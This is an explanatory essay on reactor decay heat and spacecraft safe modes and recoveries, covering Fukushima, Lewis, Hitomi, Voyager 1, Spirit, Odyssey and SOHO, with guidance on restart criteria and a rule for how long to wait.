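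The formula is a rough guide. A similar one agreed well with a calculation that tracked 1,300 kinds of fragment and 21 heavy elements (Hokkaido University, 2025). According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, formulas of this kind should overestimate the heat, but by no more than a factor of two. The formula can also underestimate the heat in the first few hours, since a commonly quoted figure for one hour after shutdown is 1.5%, which is higher than the formula gives. *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020) concludes that the Way–Wigner method gives a good estimate but is not precise enough for today's safety standards, so engineers now usually add up the contributions of the individual substances.

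### Fukushima Daiichi after the shutdown

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three reactors were running at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). According to TEPCO's *Accident Review*, the control rods went in automatically and all three reactors shut down safely. The station lost its outside power, but emergency diesel generators started and cooling continued.

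The tsunami then flooded generators and switchboards and stopped the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Five of the station's six units lost all AC power. Without the seawater pumps, the operators could no longer send the decay heat out to sea. Some cooling systems needed only battery power, but TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* records that at the three reactors that had been running, these systems stopped one after another as the batteries failed too.

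At Unit 3, the batteries survived the flood and lasted longer. According to a report by the Government of Japan, one of the unit's cooling systems restarted at 16:03 and ran until 11:36 the next morning. Assuming the reactor had run for a year before shutdown, its decay heat was then still about 0.46% of full power. Another cooling system took over for some hours but also stopped, and the cores of all three reactors eventually melted.

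In *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, TEPCO explains that the accident happened because cooling failed. To reach cold shutdown, a stable condition with the reactor's water below 100 °C, the operators had to inject water, lower the pressure and remove heat. The control rods had done all they could in the first few seconds. After that, the safe state had to be actively maintained, and the tsunami disabled much of the equipment needed to maintain it.

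### Cooling without pumps

Some newer reactors rely on gravity and evaporation instead of pumps. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to stay cool for 72 hours after an accident without outside power or any action by operators. A few valves have to open at the start. After that, hot water rises and cooler water sinks, which carries heat away from the core. Water from a tank on the roof also runs down the steel shell around the reactor and evaporates. After the 72 hours, operators have to top up the tank.

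A design like this does not depend on diesel generators that a flood could stop. It works passively for three days, which gives people time to bring in the water and pumps they will need because the heat continues for much longer.

In a molten-salt reactor, operators can drain the liquid fuel into a separate vessel in an emergency. This moves the heat but doesn't remove it, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory pointed out that the vessel needs its own emergency cooling.

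Size also matters. By the same formula, a reactor with a heat output of 10 megawatts still produces about 44 kilowatts one day after shutdown, roughly as much as two domestic boilers. If that heat can escape through the reactor's walls fast enough, nobody has to refill a tank. The designer still has to show that it can escape fast enough even on the hottest day and with dirt on the outside of the walls.

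### Disturbances that build up

When a pencil is balanced on its point, the slightest tilt grows until the pencil falls. A spinning satellite can be unstable in a similar way, depending on the axis it spins about. You can see this by tossing a paperback held shut with a rubber band. The book keeps spinning steadily if you spin it about its spine or like a frisbee, but if you flip it end over end, with the cover facing you at the start, it twists over in the air.

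The difference lies in its moments of inertia, which measure how hard it is to change the book's rotation about each axis. Suppose that I₁ is the smallest of the three, I₂ the middle one and I₃ the largest, and that the object spins at a rate Ω about the middle, or intermediate, axis. If it also wobbles slightly, turning at small rates w₁ and w₃ about the other two axes, then

dw₁/dt = −Ω w₃(I₃ − I₂)/I₁

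dw₃/dt = −Ω w₁(I₂ − I₁)/I₃.

Each wobble makes the other grow. Combining the two equations shows that the wobble grows exponentially, at a rate of

Ω√((I₃ − I₂)(I₂ − I₁)/(I₁I₃)).

For a spin about either of the other axes, one equation has the opposite sign. Each wobble then pushes the other back, so small wobbles stay small.

If the moments of inertia are in the ratio 2:3:4, the wobble grows at a rate of 0.35Ω, so it doubles about every third of a turn at any spin rate. Thrusters can still hold a satellite's intermediate axis steady, but only while the control system is working and can detect the rotation.

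### How NASA lost Lewis

NASA launched its Lewis satellite on 23 August 1997 into a temporary orbit 300 kilometres up, from which it was due to climb to 523 kilometres. According to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998), the satellite's safe mode was required to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help, but only in the higher orbit. The safe mode used thrusters to keep the satellite's intermediate axis pointed at the Sun. The only gyroscope used in that mode measured rotation about the other two axes, so the safe mode could not detect a spin about the intermediate axis.

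At first contact, the satellite had already switched to its backup processor, and controllers could not play back the recordings that might have explained why. On 25 August, they switched it back, then lost contact for two orbits. When they regained contact, the satellite was drifting, its panels were about 28 degrees off the Sun, and its battery was 43% discharged. They put it in safe mode, watched it hold steady for four hours while the battery fully recharged, and stopped work for the night.

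During the night, the thrusters probably pushed slightly unevenly, which began to turn the satellite about the axis that the gyroscope could not sense. As the spin grew, some of it moved into another axis. The gyroscope detected that, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to correct it.

The software disabled the thrusters if they fired for more than 0.225 seconds on any axis within 61.4 seconds, a rule meant to save fuel and prevent a faulty thruster from spinning up the satellite. It shut down the main set, switched to the backup processor and thrusters, and then shut those down too. The uncontrolled satellite swung round until it was spinning about the axis with its largest moment of inertia, leaving its panels nearly edge-on to the Sun.

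This happened about 11 hours after the controllers had left. For the first seven of those hours, no ground station could have reached the satellite. After that, stations were available, but nobody was on duty. When the controllers returned, the satellite was turning about twice a minute and its battery was 72% discharged. By the next contact, which lasted about five minutes, the battery was 82% discharged. They sent three short thruster commands to slow the spin, but in their hurry they addressed two of them wrongly. They never regained contact, and Lewis burned up in the atmosphere a month later.

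TRW, which built Lewis, based the control system on an earlier satellite's. The earlier satellite pointed a stable axis at the Sun and measured rotation about all three axes, so a method that was safe on it was not necessarily safe on Lewis. NASA found that engineers on a commercial satellite with a very similar design had calculated what uneven thrusters would do and avoided the problem by using more than one gyroscope in safe mode.

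NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1998) attributes the lack of continuous monitoring to a "false belief" that Lewis had a stable safe mode. TRW used a single crew to save money, which seemed acceptable because the spacecraft was supposed to stay safe for 72 hours on its own. A claim that a state is safe can therefore increase the danger if people use it to justify less monitoring.

### Hitomi's safe mode makes things worse

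Lewis became unstable while it waited. On Hitomi, an X-ray telescope that JAXA launched in February 2016, a disturbance had been building for hours before safe mode started, and safe mode made it far worse. Controllers were out of contact at the end, so JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs much of the sequence from earlier data and simulations.

At about 04:10 Japanese time on 26 March, the camera that tracks the stars stopped giving readings, leaving the software with a false estimate that the stationary telescope was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software used the reaction wheels to cancel this rotation, which made the telescope start rotating in the opposite direction. The camera soon recovered, but its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than a degree, and the software was set to reject such readings as errors.

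The panels slowly turned away from the Sun. With the telescope pointing the wrong way, the magnetic devices that normally remove excess momentum from the wheels didn't work properly, so momentum built up. During the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the wheels held 112 of the 120 units of momentum they were designed for. Three ground contacts that morning had shown signs of trouble, but controllers had no specific instructions for this kind of repeated rejection, according to Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory*.

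Within minutes of that contact, the wheels probably reached their limit. The software stopped using them and switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. This mode was meant to stop the slow rotation and find the Sun, but the thrusters' control settings were wrong, so they made the telescope spin faster. At about 10:42, the solar panels and the long structure that held some of the instruments broke off. JAXA calculated that these parts would fail at between 90 and 150 degrees a second, depending on the part and the direction of spin. In little more than half an hour, Hitomi had gone from one turn every 17 hours to at least one every four seconds.

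The wrong settings dated from four weeks earlier. The team had extended the telescope's long structure, which changed its mass distribution, so the thrusters needed new settings. One software tool produced a table that included negative numbers, which the operator had to make positive before entering them in a second tool. The operator was doing this job for the first time and did not know about that step, which no manual explained. A colleague was supposed to test the result in a simulator but did not understand that the new settings needed checking. JAXA sent them to the telescope without confirming that anyone had tested them. With these settings, some requests to slow the spin fired thrusters that increased it.

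A simple Sun sensor with a wider view could have triggered a safer response much earlier. Hitomi's sensor had an accurate range of only 20 degrees, while normal observations could tilt the telescope by up to 30, so using it as an alarm might have caused needless safe modes and lost observing time. The designers instead used the software's estimate of the Sun's direction, which was wrong in this case. If a wider sensor had been set to raise an alarm at 30 degrees, Hitomi would have set it off at about 05:30, assuming it started with its panels facing the Sun and turned at 21.7 degrees an hour. JAXA says such an alarm could have started a safe mode that used the wheels and cleared the false estimate, without needing the thrusters.

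### Who else could use a waiting system

In some buildings, electronic door locks release when the power fails. This keeps people from being trapped in a fire, but it also lets a thief walk in, so the owner may need to post a guard until the power returns. Similarly, a delivery robot that has stopped on a pavement may be no danger to anyone but still need somebody to guard it against theft.

Safe modes on satellites can create a similar problem. Operators normally encrypt commands, and the satellite ignores any that fail its checks. If the decoding unit breaks, the satellite will also ignore commands that could help repair it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations*, explain that some safe modes avoid this by using a standard preset key or accepting commands without authentication. This helps the owners recover the satellite,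 but it may also help an intruder, who then has a reason to trigger the safe mode.

Making the satellite wait a long time before it relaxes its checks gives an intruder less opportunity, but it also leaves a satellite with a genuine fault out of reach for longer. Huang and colleagues propose a delay after any request to relax the checks. The satellite reports the request to the ground, and operators can cancel it before the delay ends if they did not send it. The proposal assumes that an intruder would find it much harder to block the report and the cancellation than to forge the request. Huang and colleagues have not tested this part of the design in simulation.

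The right delay depends on how often operators can reach the satellite. A few minutes might be enough for a network in almost constant contact, but if operators contact a probe every three days, a shorter delay might end before they learn of the request. Designers can also limit the commands a safe mode accepts while its checks are relaxed, perhaps to the few needed to restore the normal checks. Any such protection has to work when the normal security system does not, so it needs to be designed and tested separately.

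### Testing a claim that a safe state is passive

TRW tested Lewis's safe mode by simulating about 144 hours, twice the required time, and the satellite stayed stable throughout. But TRW simulated the higher orbit, where the thin air causes less drag, and assumed that the thrusters pushed evenly and the satellite started without any spin. A second test, with real hardware, lasted 100 minutes and also left out uneven thrust. After the loss, engineers added uneven thrust to the simulation, and the simulated satellite spun out of control much as the real one had.

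The missing disturbance was the main flaw, but a test can also include a disturbance and be too short to show its effect. Suppose uneven thrust speeds up a satellite's spin at a constant rate and turns it through 30 degrees in the first 100 minutes. The total angle grows with the square of the time, so after 12 hours it would be about 1,560 degrees, or more than four full turns. An uncorrected wobble that doubled every third of a turn would grow by about a fifth during a 100-minute test, but over 12 hours it would double about 13 times and grow roughly 8,000-fold.

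Designers should therefore test any claim that a safe state is passive, over a stated holding time and in the conditions where people will rely on it. Lewis's safe mode was supposed to last at least 72 hours but lasted about 15. Testing it would have meant running it for at least 72 hours in the lower orbit, with uneven thrusters and nobody sending commands. If a full-length test is impossible, engineers can simulate the whole period and use shorter tests to check the disturbances in the model. They also have to repeat the tests after changing anything the safe state depends on. JAXA made changes of this kind to Hitomi when it extended the spacecraft's structure and replaced the thruster settings.

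## Planning the recovery

A safe state that lasts for weeks gives people time to plan, but they can waste it by trying fixes at random. It helps to divide a recovery into seven stages, each producing something the team will need later.

| Stage | What the team should have at the end |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the hold is stable | Readings that show steady power, temperature and pointing, and an estimate of the holding time |
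| Save the evidence | Copies of the data from before, during and after the fault, stored where a restart can't erase them |
| List explanations | Every cause that fits the evidence, including a bad measurement |
| Find a test that separates them | A result that rules out at least one explanation |
| Rehearse | The exact commands, tried on a simulator or ground copy with the same fault |
| Restore one function at a time | A check after each step that shows whether it worked |
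| Keep a way back | Commands and reserves that can return the system to its safe state |

Evidence is easy to lose, as when NEAR's data recorder lost power in 1998, but it may also survive somewhere unexpected. MAVEN was working normally when it passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025, and controllers never regained contact. They sent blind commands to restart its computer, but these failed. According to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026), engineers found the fragments of data that showed it spinning by reanalysing recordings made for a radio science experiment.

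The list of explanations should include measurement error, as Mars Odyssey's fuel supply shows. The orbiter has no fuel gauge, so engineers estimate the remaining hydrazine from how quickly the tanks warm up, since a fuller tank warms more slowly. Centrum.cz's *NASA udržuje při životě 25 let starou sondu* (2026) reports that this method gave about five kilograms in 2021 and only 2.8 in January 2022, which suggested the fuel was running out much faster than expected. Heaters on the fuel lines were also warming the tanks, which made them seem emptier than they were. In March 2023 NASA estimated that about four kilograms remained.

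If the heaters supply heat Q and the fuel warms by ΔT, the fuel's mass is roughly Q/(cΔT), where c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Ignoring the heat absorbed by the tank, four kilograms would look like 2.8 if the line heaters added 43% to the heat that engineers had counted. Repeating the measurement with the line heaters off would show which explanation is right, as long as the fuel in the lines didn't freeze. The estimate would stay the same if fuel were really short and rise if the line heaters had caused the error.

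A recovery plan may need to include separate time for collecting evidence. NASA reported that after it lost contact with its Ingenuity helicopter on Mars in May 2022, the team spent a week investigating and set aside two Martian days to gather data before it restored reliable contact.

A rehearsal is useful only if the ground copy matches the real system. TRW's simulations of Lewis did not match because they placed the spacecraft in the wrong orbit. A rehearsal should also cover the restart, because a botched restart can cause a new fault, as TESS's did in April 2024.

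Odyssey's earlier recoveries show how a team can restore functions in order. Moskowitz's *Mars Odyssey Spacecraft Bounces Back from Glitch at Red Planet* reports that in June 2012 engineers tested the spare wheel at up to 5,000 revolutions a minute, then used it to keep the orbiter pointed at Mars. They left the remaining activities for the following week. In December 2016 Odyssey went into safe mode because of uncertainty about its orientation. NASA's *Mars Odyssey orbiter recovering from precautionary pause in activity* (2016) says that engineers fixed this the same day by resetting a motion sensor and a circuit card. They planned to resume relaying data for the rovers first, and the orbiter's own science a week later. The same remedy had fixed a similar fault in December 2013 but had not prevented the trouble from coming back.

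Software updates on the International Space Station show one way to keep the option of returning to the old version. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes how controllers first send a patch to onboard storage, then load it into a computer that is not in control, and only then transfer control to that computer. The computer in control keeps running the old version until the transfer.

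### Voyager 1's unreadable data

NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. Its radio still worked, but the signal carried a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. NASA could tell that the spacecraft was receiving commands and otherwise operating normally, so the team had time to investigate.

Two units could have produced the pattern. The flight data subsystem (FDS), one of the spacecraft's three kinds of onboard computer, packages readings from the instruments and the spacecraft itself. A separate telemetry unit then passes the package to the radio. The team traced the problem to the FDS and tried restarting it, but the data remained unreadable.

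A signal took about 22.5 hours to reach Voyager 1, so every test took nearly two days. On 1 March 2024 the team sent a command that NASA called a "poke", which prompted the FDS to try different sequences in its software in case one of them avoided a damaged section. Part of the signal that came back on 3 March differed from the rest. It wasn't in the usual format, but an engineer with the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas, decoded it. By 10 March the team knew it contained a copy of the entire FDS memory.

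The engineers compared this with a copy from before the fault. In April NASA reported that about 3% of the FDS memory was corrupt, probably because a single chip had stopped working. An energetic particle from space might have hit the chip, or the chip might have worn out after 46 years. The team didn't need to know which, because the remedy was the same either way and a diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose the next step safely.

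Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers moved the code it had held. No single free space in the FDS was large enough for all of it. They divided the code into pieces, stored them in different places, and corrected the references between them so that the pieces still worked together.

They started with the code that packages data about the spacecraft's condition, which would also show whether the move had worked. They sent the code on 18 April, and on 20 April they saw readable data about the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months. Two of the four operating instruments resumed sending science data in May, and by 13 June NASA reported that all four had.

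The whole recovery took about seven months, a delay Voyager 1 could tolerate. Its nuclear power source weakens by about four watts a year, according to Howell (2026) in *NASA's Voyager 1 probe bounces back from communications glitch in interstellar space*, so it lost little more than two watts in that time.

### Spirit's restart loop

NASA's Spirit rover had much less time. On 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after landing on Mars, it stopped sending normal data. Over the next two days controllers received only occasional beeps and fragments. These showed that the computer had restarted more than 60 times. The rover was supposed to sleep at night to save power, but the restarts kept it awake and drained its battery.

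Engineers suspected the flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Spirit stored files there, and its software read them each time it started. On 24 January controllers commanded the computer to start without the flash memory, using only its working memory, and the restarts stopped.

The command was a good test because the computer would probably have kept restarting if the trouble had been outside the flash memory, such as in the power supply. It was also a good first remedy, since it let the rover sleep and recharge. But it could not show whether the flash chips were broken or the files on them were causing the problem.

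The files were the cause. Each time it started, the software built a list of them in working memory. After seven months in flight and 18 days on Mars, Spirit had accumulated so many files that the list no longer fitted. The start failed, and the computer kept retrying with the same files. NASA's design rules would break such a loop by making each restart rely on less saved data, but here people had to break it from Earth.

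Starting without flash was only a temporary solution, because working memory loses its contents whenever the rover sleeps. The team deleted old files and then, in early February, erased and reformatted the flash memory. New software in the spring helped the rover handle the problem better. Its twin, Opportunity, had landed on 25 January with the same software, so the team also knew from the diagnosis to watch how many files that rover was storing.

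### Perseverance and Odyssey on hold

The two Mars missions that stopped in autumn 2026 are examples of recoveries whose outcome is still unknown. Both of Perseverance's relay radios have been set aside, so the rover now sends data straight to Earth through its main antenna, which carries far less than the relay radios' maximum of two megabits per second. Engineers have paused its experiments and imaging to leave room for diagnostic data. According to *Trouble at Mars*, the mission's website had published no new raw images since 7 November.

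Jspace News reports that the team is working on the spare radio first and will then turn to the main one. That seems sensible, since the spare still transmits. All else being equal, half the power could support about half the data rate, which might still be much better than the direct link. Before using the spare, the engineers need to know why its power fell and whether running it could cause further damage.

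Odyssey stopped both science and relay work while engineers at JPL and at Lockheed Martin, which built and operates the orbiter, kept testing the wheel that had moved once on command. Before the stall, Odyssey could have kept operating until at least the end of 2028 if it used little fuel, according to UA.News' *NASA suspends two Mars missions’ science operations*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. If it pointed with thrusters alone, its fuel would last one to two months, which means it would use fuel at least a dozen times as fast.

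The two holds therefore have very different consequences. Perseverance gets its power from a nuclear source and sits on the ground, so a longer investigation mainly reduces the science it can do. Odyssey may have to use fuel while it waits. On 19 November NASA hoped both would return to science by the end of the month, but as of 30 November it had not announced that either had, Techno-Science reports. Even if Odyssey recovers fully, Perseverance will need a working relay radio to use it.

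### Who should bring the system back

People planned all these recoveries, and engineers disagree about how often that should be necessary. Braun thinks a satellite in safe mode should turn nothing back on until ground controllers tell it to. Once it has started shedding loads to save power, she would abandon all automatic recovery until people have fixed the problem and the satellite is again generating more power than it uses. She admits that this can be controversial, because many satellites carry sophisticated recovery software and some can diagnose and repair minor faults themselves. But recovery software can't cover every situation, and it may have bugs.

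Conventional fault protection follows fixed rules and then waits for people. Amini and colleagues propose software that would let the spacecraft do more itself. The software keeps a list of goals, such as tracking which way the spacecraft is pointing, and uses models of the hardware to work out which parts are working. If the spacecraft loses track of its direction, the software can plan another way to find it, perhaps from camera images, and carry on.

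The paper's estimate that such software could deal with about half of safe modes is hard to check. It is based on past events in Imken's database, which a chart sorts by how long normal work stopped, but the paper gives no rule for deciding which events the software could have handled. According to the caption, about half might be "averted", while according to the text, the software might mitigate their impact. These claims differ because a spacecraft that recovers quickly from safe mode has still entered it.

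The paper then assumes that avoiding half the events would save half the lost time, which gives an extra week of work a year for each spacecraft and 11 weeks across NASA's space observatories. That is right only if the avoidable safe modes last as long as the others. Simple faults are probably easier for software to handle, but they are quicker for people to fix too. On Pujari and colleagues' curve, the shortest half of recoveries accounts for only about 18% of total recovery time.

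Waiting for a radio contact and restoring normal operations add about two days to every event, however quick the recovery. Including those delays, avoiding the half of events with the quickest recoveries would save about a third of the lost time, and avoiding the slowest half would save about two-thirds. By the paper's figures, each spacecraft loses about two weeks a year, so it would gain about five to nine days a year, and the observatories together would gain about seven to 15 weeks. If the typical loss is under 2% of operating time instead of 4%, the gains would be less than half as large. These figures assume that the software avoids the safe modes entirely and causes no new ones.

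Some evidence supports parts of the proposal. A small satellite called IPEX planned its own observations for a year, although planning observations is easier than repairing a spacecraft. In tests for a future rover, diagnostic software found hardware problems that people had missed. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still need better ways to verify the software's plans and to reconstruct its decisions afterwards. If engineers can't reconstruct those decisions, they might not be able to tell what had gone wrong on a spacecraft that repaired itself.

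Voyager 1 recovered without help in October 2026. It missed check-ins on 18 and 19 October, and its signal returned on 20 October, before engineers could send a fix. Howell reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the computers had switched to the backup group, as they are programmed to do when they detect a problem. A command now takes almost a day to reach the spacecraft and the reply takes almost another, so people could hardly have restored contact sooner. On 29 October, JPL was still investigating the cause.

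This is a good argument for letting a distant spacecraft restore its own contact with Earth. It is only weak evidence for onboard diagnosis, because Voyager 1 followed a fixed rule and nobody yet knows why the thrusters went offline. It also fits poorly with the strictest reading of Braun's advice, although her main concern is a satellite that is running out of power.

Whether a spacecraft should recover alone or wait for people depends partly on whether it can stay safe until help arrives. If it could lose power before a command reached it, it has to act alone. If it can wait safely for a month, people can examine the evidence before anything changes. It is reasonable to let the spacecraft restore whatever keeps it running and in contact, but leave its instruments off until people decide otherwise. Designers could let it handle other faults once they have tested the software's response and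 know that people can reverse it.

### What a restart criterion should state

A restart criterion is a condition, written down beforehand, that must be met before the system leaves the safe state. It should state what evidence the team needs, who decides, and what would send the system back to the safe state.

Before critical events, space missions use something similar called a go/no-go checkpoint, where engineers compare measurements with conditions they set in advance. Hayden and Tumer reviewed several NASA accidents and listed the measurements available before each decision, along with the intended and actual results. In their account, Mars Polar Lander cut its engine 40 metres above the ground in 1999 because a sensor falsely indicated touchdown. Checking the altimeter as well could have prevented this. A restart criterion should likewise require two independent signs that a part works,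 wherever the system has them.

The evidence also has to cover any spare that the system will restart on. When the Curiosity rover had computer trouble in 2018, its team turned to a backup computer. That computer had been the main one until it had a hardware failure and a software problem on the rover's 200th Martian day. The mission's project scientist, Vasavada, wrote that engineers had since addressed both. Before a restart in such a case, somebody needs to check whether "addressed" means that engineers repaired the fault, found a way around it, or only watched it stop.

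The amount of evidence needed before a restart depends on whether people can undo it. Hayden and Tumer distinguish events whose failure has irreversible consequences from those where people may still find a workaround. Switching on a camera for a minute usually needs less evidence than starting an engine burn.

Testing alone may never provide enough evidence. Suppose Odyssey's wheel now stalls at random, once every ten days on average. A test of T days would reveal this with probability 1 − e^(−T/10). A one-day test would catch it only about 10% of the time, and a week-long test about half the time. To reach 95%, engineers would have to run the wheel for 30 days. If it stalled early and the thrusters had to take over, there might not be enough fuel left to try again.

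The team could instead let the wheel return to work after a shorter test and decide in advance when to stop using it. The space shuttle's flight rules did something similar by requiring a docked shuttle to keep enough propellant for an emergency undocking and a return to the nearest landing site. For Odyssey, a criterion might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- **Evidence:** the wheel has run for seven days at its normal speeds, its motor has drawn the usual current, and the orbiter's pointing has stayed steady.
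- **Decision:** the project manager approves the restart after the engineers responsible for the wheel, the fuel and the whole spacecraft have reviewed the results.
- **Return to the safe state:** the software switches the instruments off and puts the orbiter in safe mode if the wheel falls behind its commanded speed for ten seconds. Controllers do the same if the fuel drops to what the thrusters would need for 30 days.

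## When to resist pressure to restore service

A written restart criterion works only if the team keeps to it while other people are waiting for the system to come back. On the night of 24 June 1998, the operators of SOHO, an ESA and NASA solar observatory, had a written procedure for recovering it from safe mode. The procedure required a certain gyroscope to be spinning and the operators to examine the data SOHO had stored just before it stopped. They checked neither, and they lost contact with the spacecraft less than five and a half hours after the first stop.

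The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) reconstructed that night in its final report, *SOHO Mission Interruption*. It concluded that a series of errors on the ground had caused the loss and that nothing on board had gone wrong.

### SOHO's crowded week

SOHO had been observing the Sun since 1996 from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. It carried three gyroscopes, or gyros, to measure its roll (its rotation about the line to the Sun). Safe mode used gyro A to control the roll. Gyro B triggered an alarm if the spacecraft rolled too fast. In normal operation, the computer used gyro C when it steered with thrusters.

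Gyros wear out, so SOHO's operations team stopped them whenever it could. In February 1997 the team changed an existing list of commands so that it could also stop gyro A. Onboard software was supposed to restart the gyro if SOHO entered safe mode, but the changed list left that software switched off. An engineer from SOHO's manufacturer had told the team by email that it must switch the software back on every time it stopped gyro A. The person who changed the list didn't know the system well enough to include the command that did this, and nobody outside the operations team reviewed the change. The team first used the changed list to stop gyro A on 24 June 1998.

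Between that day and 29 June, the team planned to calibrate the gyros, reset the speeds of the reaction wheels, roll the spacecraft for 24 hours, correct its orbit and load new software. It had previously done this kind of work in separate blocks, each within a 12-hour day shift. This time it ran the gyro and wheel work as one continuous sequence for the first time, with no extra staff and no spare time in the schedule. NASA's simulator had indicated problems with the plan. When the sequence began, engineers were still trying to find out why ESA's simulator gave different results.

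### The night of 24 June

SOHO went into safe mode at 23:16 Universal Time. A mistake in another command list had left gyro B on a high sensitivity setting, so it reported a roll 20 times faster than the real one and set off the alarm. SOHO kept its solar panels facing the Sun, but gyro A, which it needed to control its roll, was not spinning.

Four minutes later the operators moved from a new control room that was still being tested to their old one. They declared an emergency to get a larger antenna, and data resumed at 23:55. At 01:25, a little over two hours after the stop, they began the recovery. They found and corrected the wrong setting on gyro B, but did not notice that gyro A had stopped.

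At 02:20 the main computer took over the steering and began using gyro A. A healthy gyro reports a slight rotation when the spacecraft is still, so the computer subtracts that amount from each reading. Gyro A had stopped and was reporting zero, so the subtraction produced an apparent roll of about 0.6 degrees an hour.

Over 14 minutes this imaginary roll added up to about 0.14 degrees, and the computer fired thrusters to correct it, which made SOHO actually roll. Gyro A still read zero, so the computer registered no effect and kept firing. After 44 seconds gyro B detected the spin, and at 02:35 SOHO entered safe mode for the second time.

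Gyro A now showed no roll, while gyro B showed a roll that kept changing. The operators decided that gyro B was faulty, although it was the one measuring correctly. They could have worked this out from the thruster firings and the Sun sensor readings, because repeated firings should change the roll, and gyro A showed no change. Standard procedure required a formal review before anyone declared such an important part broken, but nobody called one. The operators began the second recovery 46 minutes after the stop, and at 03:53 they switched gyro B off, which also disabled the alarm for excessive roll.

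The computer took control again at 04:20, still relying on gyro A. At 04:35 the thrusters began to spin the spacecraft up, and this time there was no roll alarm to stop them. SOHO entered safe mode for the third time at 04:38, when it was pointing more than five degrees away from the Sun. Vandenbussche, in *SOHO’s Recovery* (1999), estimates that it was spinning at about seven degrees a second by then, far faster than safe mode could control. Telemetry stopped at 04:43:56.

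### Waiting and checking

SOHO's designers intended its safe mode to last at least 48 hours so that engineers could understand a problem before sending further commands. The team used a little over two hours of that time after the first stop and less than one hour after the second. It had taken a similar shortcut in March 1998, which put SOHO straight back into safe mode but did no lasting harm. The NASA/ESA board thought this earlier experience had given the team false confidence.

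One success is weak evidence that a shortcut is safe, and the March recovery was only a partial success because it caused a second stop. The team could have treated that second stop as a warning, but it had put off a recommended review of its software and procedures to do other work.

Waiting 48 hours would not have been enough by itself, because safe mode could not control SOHO's roll without gyro A. This did little immediate harm after the first stop, when SOHO was hardly rolling, but after the second it was already rolling and safe mode had no reliable way to slow it. The designers' 48-hour figure assumed a working safe mode, much as the 72-hour figure for Lewis assumed a higher orbit. Before relying on the holding time, the team needed to check that the safe state was stable, which is the first stage of any recovery.

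Checking gyro A would have been quick. SOHO had stored the last three sets of readings before each stop, and these would have shown that the gyro was not spinning. The old control room could not display them in a convenient form, a problem reported in 1994. The new control room could, but nobody displayed them there before the team moved out. According to the NASA/ESA board, checking gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss.

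Nobody insisted on the check because the people in the control room had a timetable to get back to and nobody had the job of telling them to stop. After the first stop, a scientist asked for commands to keep an instrument at the right temperature. This took up the time of one of the few engineers who knew the spacecraft well, who was also working on the simulator disagreement. ESA had put a scientist in charge of the mission once the spacecraft was working in orbit, and NASA's operations director spent less than a tenth of his time on SOHO. The board found that neither agency had a manager who clearly spoke for the safety of the spacecraft.

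### Getting SOHO back

The spin left SOHO's solar panels almost edge-on to the Sun. The essential equipment needed two batteries, but only one was connected to the spacecraft. Three of the four regulators that drew power from the batteries had switched themselves off between January 1997 and May 1998, and nobody had noticed. The board found no evidence that this contributed to the spin, though it may have cut short the last minutes of data.

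Vandenbussche writes that engineers modelled the SOHO spacecraft's motion and predicted that it would settle into a steady spin about an axis that kept a nearly fixed direction in space. As SOHO moved around the Sun, the Sun's direction would change by about a degree a day, and after roughly 90 days sunlight would reach the panels during half of each turn. SOHO's orbit would begin to diverge quickly in mid-November, so the team had several weeks to save it.

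On 23 July the 305-metre Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a radar signal towards SOHO, and a 70-metre antenna in California picked up the echo. SOHO was where the engineers expected, turning about once a minute. On 3 August ground stations detected its radio signal in bursts of two to ten seconds. The batteries were too flat to stay connected to their chargers, so controllers had to keep resending the charging command. After ten hours of this, on 8 August, SOHO sent its first readable data.

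SOHO's hydrazine had frozen. The team thawed the tank from 12 to 28 August, then thawed the pipes by alternating two hours of charging the batteries with five hours of heating. On 16 September the engineers used the thrusters to stop the spin and turn SOHO to the Sun, although two thrusters were probably still frozen. SOHO returned to its normal mode on 25 September. The team began restarting the instruments on 5 October and finished a month later.

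SOHO therefore did no science for at least 102 days. A two-day wait would have been worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of such an interruption by only two percentage points. This calculation leaves out the possibility of never recovering SOHO, which seemed quite likely in July.

### A rule for how long to wait

We can make this comparison more precise. Let t be the number of days that a system has been on hold, and p(t) the probability that restarting it at that moment would destroy it. L is what its owners would lose if that happened, c is the cost of each day of downtime, and h is the probability per day of losing the system during the hold itself. The team should keep waiting while

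−p′(t)L > c + hL(1 − p).

Here p′(t) is the rate of change of the restart risk. It is negative when the risk is falling, so the left side is the expected loss the team avoids by waiting each extra day. The right side is the cost of a day's downtime plus the expected loss from the hold. The factor 1 − p appears because a loss during the hold matters only if the system would have survived the restart.

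Suppose p = 0.2e^(−2t), where t is in days. An immediate restart has a 20% chance of destroying the system, and each day of investigation cuts the remaining risk by about 86%. If L is 1,000 days of science and c is one day of science per day, the left side of the rule is 400e^(−2t).

If the hold is quite safe, with h = 0.001 per day, the two sides are equal after about 2.6 days, when the restart risk has fallen to 0.1%. If the hold is dangerous, with h = 0.05 per day, the team should restart after about one day and accept a restart risk of 2.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how large the loss from a bad decision can be. The table gives the total expected loss, in days of science, for different waiting times.

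| Time waited | Expected loss if h = 0.001 | Expected loss if h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 days | 200 days |
| 2 hours | 169 days | 173 days |
| 1 day | 29 days | 75 days |
| 2 days | 8 days | 100 days |
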